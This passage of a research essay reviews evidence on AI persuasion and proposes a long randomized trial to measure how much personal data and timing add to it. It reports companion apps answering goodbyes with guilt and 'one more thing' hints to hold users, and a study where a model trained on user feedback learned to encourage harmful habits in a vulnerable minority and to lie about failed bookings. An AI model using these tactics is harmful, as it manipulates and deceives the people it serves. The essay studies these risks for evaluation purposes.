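AI's persuasive advantage also seems to depend on the subject. Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either talk with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that argued for one side. The model did better than the cards at changing beliefs about public policy and finance, and at getting people to sign a policy petition or invest a bonus. On health, where people chose between two invented food supplements, it had no detectable advantage in getting them to pay for a trial or consult an adviser. When it wasn't explicitly told to manipulate, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. AI's influence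 over health choices may therefore underestimate its influence on other subjects, though picking a supplement has little in common with taking a walk.

### The moment of goodbye

A companion app, which offers a chatbot as a friend or partner, has an obvious moment to act when a user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how often users do this. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 12% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer ones were more likely to contain one.

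They then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app and said goodbye after four exchanges. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this, and including it lowers the overall rate to 31%. The users were simulated, although the paper's abstract calls the conversations "1,200 real farewells".

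De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 paid participants chat for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Participants then had to say goodbye, and the chatbot gave one of six replies at random. After the reply, participants could leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
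|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell (control) | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretending to hold the person back | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the person is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Plea not to leave it | 0.93 | 42 |

The hint raised the number of messages nearly 16-fold and the time spent chatting sixfold. The paper's headline figure of "up to 14×" comes from the experiments, although Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) presents it as something that happened on the apps. The standardized effect on time was 1.02, far above the 0 to 0.15 that seems realistic for timing and personalization in health programs, but it amounted to only 82 extra seconds of chat. Across the manipulative replies, three quarters of the people who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, so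 part of the extra engagement was people trying to end the conversation.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because everyone got a reply at the same point in the chat and only its content varied. A test of timing would randomize both the message (the hint or a neutral line) and when it appears (at goodbye or midway through the chat), then measure how much longer people stay after it. Timing probably matters a lot for this outcome, since a plea to stay can only delay someone who is about to leave. But the hint might prolong a conversation at any time, because people want to know what comes next.

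Personalization had no role, because everyone in a group got the same sentence. Familiarity didn't seem to matter either. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked about as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. The health programs had to infer good moments from step counts or toothbrush data, but a chat user types the cue directly. These results support the fear that a system can exploit the right moment, and suggest that it may need very little personal data to do so.

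People's resistance to manipulation may not protect them much, because the most effective tactic didn't provoke it. When 1,137 other people read these exchanges, the plea and the attempt to hold the person back made them much more inclined to stop using such an app (70 and 74 on a 100-point scale, compared with 46 after a neutral reply). The hint, which kept people longest, scored 43.

### When only a few people are susceptible

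An average effect can be small because everyone responds a little or because a few people respond a lot. Suppose a tactic raises the chance of a harmful choice by 25 percentage points for 2% of people and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 0.5 percentage points. The first HeartSteps trial analysed 37 people, and a group of that size would have a 47% chance of including no susceptible people. A trial the size of PEARL would include well over a hundred, but its group averages would not separate them from everyone else.

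Micro-randomized trials are in principle good for finding people who respond unusually strongly to messages, because they collect many comparisons for each participant. In Oralytics, the estimated effect of messages on one person would have had a standard error of about 15 seconds of brushing, so an effect of 60 seconds would have been easy to detect. But researchers would have to look for such effects, and the people most at risk from a manipulative chatbot may be quite different from people who join a dental trial.

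*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how an AI could learn to find a susceptible minority without anyone intending it. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to get approval from simulated users. In one setting, the users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. Most users rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful habit. The model learned to encourage the habit in that 2% while behaving properly with everyone else.

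This model scored about the same as before training on standard benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so those tests did not detect the change. Adding safety data during training did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in a ticket-booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking at all.

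Other AI models played all the users, and the researchers wrote the susceptible users' preferences into the instructions. The experiments therefore show that a model trained on feedback can learn to find and exploit a vulnerable group if one exists, but not how large such a group is or how strongly its members would respond.

That was in 2024, with models that are now old, but the concern has since spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users, and says research has shifted from mass misinformation towards sycophancy and emotional exploitation. The health trials offer little reassurance about this, because the average effect could be small even if the effect on one person in fifty were large.

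### Half a percentage point across ten million people

Even an effect that is small for everyone can matter at scale. If personalization raises the share of people who make some choice by 0.5 percentage points, it changes 50,000 choices among 10 million people. If those choices are votes that switch from one candidate to another, the margin between the two moves by 100,000 votes.

The British conversation experiments found that personal data added about that much, 0.43 points, but on a 100-point scale of agreement. If opinions were spread evenly, with 1% of people at each point, a half-point shift would make 0.5% of people change sides, or 50,000 in a population of 10 million. If opinions were polarized, with only 0.2% of people at each point near the middle, the same shift would make 10,000 change sides.

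Those people also have to see the message, and participants in these experiments were paid to give it their attention. If one person in ten would have the conversation unpaid, the 10,000 becomes 1,000. If 40% of the effect survives a month, roughly as in the British follow-ups, 400 remain. Apart from the 40%, these inputs are invented, but a real campaign would face each step. Getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and exposure can be very uneven. Schroeder and colleagues cite Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

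The AI's effect on attitudes may also overstate or understate its effect on behaviour. In the petition experiments, the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, although with so few conditions, a moderate correlation is still possible.

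In the second experiment, signing rose by 19.7 percentage points while support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. An attitude survey would have missed most of this effect, because the persuasion worked mainly by getting existing supporters to act. But signing a petition is much easier than changing a vote, and the experiments didn't test whether personal data would have produced more signatures.

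## What should tests of a model's persuasiveness measure?

Most current tests measure a model's total persuasive effect. That may be enough to decide whether a model is too persuasive to release, but it doesn't help the developer choose between limiting what a chatbot remembers about its users and concentrating on checking its facts. A test without personal data may also understate how persuasive the same model can be in a product that remembers months of conversations.

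### What developers and governments test now

OpenAI used to track persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, its process for handling capabilities that could cause severe harm. It dropped persuasion in the version announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), arguing that persuasion doesn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found this reasoning unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Shyam Krishna, a RAND Europe researcher quoted in Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as an issue for society and regulators.

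OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how the company meets its obligations under California law and the EU's code of practice, does list harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. It also lists cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but defines levels of capability only for those three. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. That makes some sense for influence operations, which often leave traces such as networks of linked accounts. But monitoring has no comparison group, so it can reveal that someone is using a model to persuade people but not how much the model changed their minds.

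The EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act and the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI both define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. Neither prescribes a particular experiment. OpenAI interprets the code as allowing a company to release a model without first measuring its persuasiveness.

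Google does set a threshold in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. Google measures that harm against a world without generative AI and calls the threshold exploratory. Version 3.1 dates from April and was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes an assessment against the threshold and independent external testing.

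The threshold refers to change "over the course of interactions", which could cover months of use. The published experiments behind Google's approach, by Akbulut and colleagues, cover one conversation of at least five turns. Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and also actions such as signing a petition, which most studies don't measure. Of the 12 effects that Hölbling and colleagues pooled, ten concerned attitudes, one an intention and one behaviour. Two of the ten counted as attitudes, though, were ratings of how effective a message seemed.

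The experiments compared the model with static cards and otherwise varied only whether it was instructed to use manipulative tactics, so they can't detect a gain from personalization or timing.

A test of persuasiveness has to measure effects on people as well as the text a model produces. On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs or got people to act. Counting manipulative replies alone would have made the first version look more than three times as dangerous.

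Other tests measure only whether a model is willing to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request. Willingness matters for safeguards, but a model that agrees to persuade may still be bad at it.

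The large British conversation experiments, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute took part, come closest to what is needed because they compared the same models with and without personal data and followed some people for a month. But each person had only one conversation about a given issue, and its timing did not depend on the person's state.

| Approach | What it measures | Gain from personalization? | Gain from timing? |
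|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, monitoring after release | Misuse of deployed models | No | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Beliefs and small commitments after one conversation | No | No |
| Kowal and colleagues | Willingness to persuade | No | No |
| British conversation experiments | Attitudes after one conversation, some again a month later | Yes | No |

In evaluations under its framework, Google tries to give a model the kinds of additions that real systems built on it are likely to have. By that reasoning, tests of persuasion should give the model additions such as a memory, a file on the user and some control over when to raise a subject.

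### A trial that separates the parts

In a trial that could measure both gains, participants would use an AI assistant for everyday tasks for eight weeks. In two sessions a week, the assistant would also raise a subject chosen by the researchers, such as which of two charities deserves support. The researchers would keep the same version of one model throughout and randomly assign each person to one of five arms:

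1. No persuasion: the assistant discusses something neutral for the same length of time.
2. Best generic message: it makes the case that worked best in a pilot with other people, using no personal data and no memory of earlier sessions.
3. False personalization: it has instructions to tailor its case, but gets another participant's file.
4. True personalization: it has the same instructions and the person's own file, including earlier conversations and the arguments that seemed to work.
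5. Adaptive timing: it does the same as in arm 4, but an algorithm picks the two sessions each week. In the other arms, a random draw picks them.

The gain from personalization is the difference between arms 4 and 2, and the gain from timing is the difference between arms 5 and 4. As in the British experiments, the first difference measures how much stored data adds to an ordinary conversation.

If false personalization works as well as true personalization, the effect comes from the instructions to tailor rather than from the data. The false-personalization arm can't replace the generic arm, because a badly fitted message can put people off. In arms 3 and 4, the assistant also needs instructions not to mention the file, or people with the wrong one would notice at once.

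The algorithm in arm 5 must use exactly two sessions a week, as the other arms do. It could base its decisions on the time of day, the length of recent replies, what the person has said about their mood, or signs that they are about to leave.

The researchers should also randomly assign half of the participants to hear the case for one charity and half to hear the case for the other, and then measure how far participants move towards their assigned charity. This cancels out the effect of news that makes everyone favour one charity, and it keeps the trial from shifting thousands of people in the same direction.

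### What to record, and when

The main behavioural outcome could be how each participant splits a weekly £2 bonus between themselves and the two charities, on a page without the chatbot. Participants would also rate both charities from 0 to 100 before the trial and after the eighth week. Both measures are necessary because the petition experiments showed that one can predict the other poorly.

The researchers would repeat both measures three months after the last session, with no contact in between. A program could get better results every week by reaching people when they feel generous, and still have no effect left by then.

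Tests of persuasiveness should report accuracy among their main results. In the British experiments, methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checkers should check a random sample of claims from each arm without knowing which arm the claims came from. If the personalized assistant is more persuasive but also makes up more claims, part of its advantage may come from those claims.

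Besides averages, researchers should report how many people in each arm moved by a large amount, such as 30 points or more. They should name likely high-risk groups in advance, such as lonely people or very heavy users, instead of searching for them afterwards. They should also recruit in more than one country. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, outcomes differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries.

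### How many people would it take?

For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the standardized difference the trial should be able to detect. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of finding a difference that really exists. Because d is squared, halving it quadruples the number of people.

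| Difference to detect | People per arm | Five arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 700 | 3,500 |
| 0.09 | 1,900 | 9,700 |
| 0.07 | 3,200 | 16,000 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 87,000 |

A difference of 0.07 is a reasonable target because it lies near the middle of the 0 to 0.15 range from the health trials. PEARL, with about 1,900 people per group in its analysis, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.09 or more. A trial would need more people than most cities could supply to detect a difference of 0.03, which is roughly what personal data added in the British experiments.

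With 3,200 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.05 on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would rule out a gain of 0.1.

Several adjustments change the total:

- Testing both main comparisons, with a correction for having two chances of a false positive, raises the number per arm from 3,200 to about 3,900.
- Taking account of people's answers before the trial lowers it. If those answers have a correlation of 0.7 with the final ones, the trial needs only 51% as many people (1 − 0.7²), or about 2,000 per arm.
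- If a fifth of participants drop out, the researchers must recruit about 2,500 per arm to end up with 2,000.

The no-persuasion arm could also be much smaller than the others, because persuasion as a whole has a much larger effect than personalization. With 1,000 people in that arm and 3,200 in the generic arm, the trial could still detect an overall effect of 0.1.

### What repeated randomization can save

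For immediate outcomes, the researchers could instead randomly choose one of the five versions at each session. A thousand people with 16 sessions each would provide 16,000 outcomes. The estimates would be about as precise as those from 16,000 people with one session each if the analysis removed stable differences between people and the sessions were otherwise nearly independent.

Sessions wouldn't be independent if they all covered the same subject, because someone convinced by a generic message on Monday would already be convinced when the personalized one came on Thursday. Using a new subject for each session would largely solve this. The trial would then test how well the assistant uses what it learns about a person over time, but not what happens when it presses the same point for weeks.

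*Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* gives a sample-size formula for trials like this, with several kinds of message and a yes-or-no outcome such as signing a petition. Its definitions also show why the savings disappear as outcomes become more lasting. When an outcome covers several decision points, the paper defines a message's effect as the difference it makes if no other message follows during that time, so the analysis can use only the occasions when no other message happened to follow.

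Suppose each session has a 20% chance of containing no persuasion, and researchers measure the outcome two weeks later, after three more sessions. The chance that all three contain no persuasion is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so only about 128 of 16,000 sessions would be usable. Researchers could define the effect differently and let the usual schedule continue, but the later messages would add a lot of noise to the estimate of a single message's effect.

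Measuring the result of the whole eight weeks still requires many participants, even with repeated randomization. Someone who has received all five versions has only one final habit, and researchers can't tell which version produced it. Attitudes are a partial exception. If the 16 topics are unrelated, researchers can ask about each one again a month later and get 16 separate answers per person.

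Repeated draws can also help to find susceptible people, but only to a limited extent. With 16 sessions, about 13 would contain persuasion and three would not, so the estimated effect for one person would have a standard error of about 0.6 standard deviations. Even if persuasion did nothing, about 23 people in 1,000 would appear to respond by more than twice the standard error. If 2% of people were truly susceptible, they would number 20 in 1,000. To separate the two groups, researchers would have to test the apparent responders again, which is acceptable only with topics on which being persuaded does no harm.

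### A small trial that has already done this with AI

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* shows that repeated randomization works with conversational AI. For five weeks, 25 psychotherapy students held spoken practice sessions with patients played by a language model. After each session, the program randomly chose one of four reviews, which differed in whether they included feedback from a second AI model and whether they asked students to reflect on the whole session or on particular things they had said.

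The students decided when to practise, so each finished session created a decision point. This suits chatbots, which people mostly open when they want something. It also makes the amount of data unpredictable. The number of draws per student ranged from 1 to 14, with a median of 7.

Students found AI feedback combined with reflection on particular remarks the most useful. They rated it 1.29 points higher on a seven-point scale than a general reflection without feedback (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 2.29). In the next session, however, they used fewer strong questions, one of the skills they were practising. This result may be due to chance, because the researchers looked at four skills and its confidence interval only just excludes zero. Still, it is another case in which what people said about an AI's influence did not match what they did afterwards.

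The trial also had practical problems that a larger one would have to solve. Students rated only 91 of the 171 sessions. A software fault hid the questions about the whole session from some students, and the main analysis treated those students as unavailable at those times, though the researchers repeated the analysis with those sessions included. A program should decide who is available before the random draw, because removing sessions afterwards from only some of the conditions can make the conditions differ.

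The tool taught skills and wasn't meant to change anyone's opinions, and everyone got the same kinds of review at the same point. So the trial supports the method but doesn't show how much personalization or timing would add to persuasion.

### Consent, debriefing and stopping rules

Participants should know from the start that an AI will try to influence them, that it may use their data and choose when to do so, and that they won't learn the details until the end. This may make them more critical than ordinary users. Hiding the persuasion altogether would be more realistic but hard to justify over eight weeks.

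Akbulut and colleagues avoided real harm by inventing the charities, investment funds and food supplements in their experiments. Afterwards, participants got a video and a written explanation, and had to pass a quiz on both. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind has released the materials for running such studies and is still working out how to ethically test higher-stakes subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs.

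Debriefing is harder in a long trial. If the researchers explain everything after week eight, the measurement three months later will include only the effects that survive the explanation. If they wait until after that measurement, people may go on believing something false in the meantime. A reasonable compromise is to correct any false claims in every arm as soon as contact ends, and give the full explanation after the final measurement. This would lower the measured lasting effect of false claims, but a more exact estimate isn't worth leaving thousands of people misinformed. The charities should receive the money only after participants have had a chance to change their decisions.

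The trial needs stopping rules for each participant as well as for the whole study. Participants should be able to leave with one click, and the assistant must never try to talk them out of it. If someone shows signs of distress, the assistant should stop persuading and a person should step in. During the trial, an independent board should see the most extreme individual results as well as the averages, and be able to close an arm. The board can act on weak evidence of harm, but it would need much stronger evidence to stop early because personalization seems to work, since checking the data repeatedly produces more false positives.

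Such rules exclude some of the people researchers worry about most, including those in a mental health crisis. No ethical trial can directly measure how strongly a chatbot could influence them.

### Can simulated people stand in?

Simulated participants cost little, need no debriefing, and can finish eight weeks of conversations in an afternoon. They are useful for studying what a model does, and could show whether the assistant uses the right file, how often it lies, and whether it tries to stop people from leaving.

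Simulated conversations are much less useful for measuring how much a model persuades people. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in simulated conversations than in those with real people, probably because simulated and real participants behave differently. The simulations therefore gave a somewhat misleading picture even of the model's behaviour.

Measuring personalization with simulated people is also partly circular. If researchers give one model a description of a person to play and give the persuading model the same description, they mainly test whether the two models interpret it alike. Timing is even harder to measure, because a simulated person isn't tired after work unless someone writes that into the instructions, along with an assumption about how tiredness changes the response. A simulator would have to be accurate to within a few hundredths of a standard deviation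 to detect a gain of 0.07, and only a trial with real people could establish that accuracy.

### Cost and the pace of new models

A large developer could afford this. If each person spends three hours and 20 minutes on the persuasive sessions and surveys at £10 an hour, and receives £18 in bonuses, paying 16,000 people would take about £800,000, plus staff and computing. Academic groups would struggle to pay that, but they could run the version with 1,000 people and fresh draws.

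The more serious objection is that the trial would take too long. Eight weeks of contact and a three-month wait add up to about five months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and a five-month trial could hardly fit into that schedule.

A developer could instead run the long trial on a model already in use, and give each new model a short test of its total effect. The long trial would show what share of the effect comes from personal data and timing, and how much of the effect lasts. Those shares might be similar for later models, but the British experiments are only weak evidence of that. Developers would therefore need to repeat the long trial every year or so, and sooner if a product gained a much longer memory or began initiating conversations.
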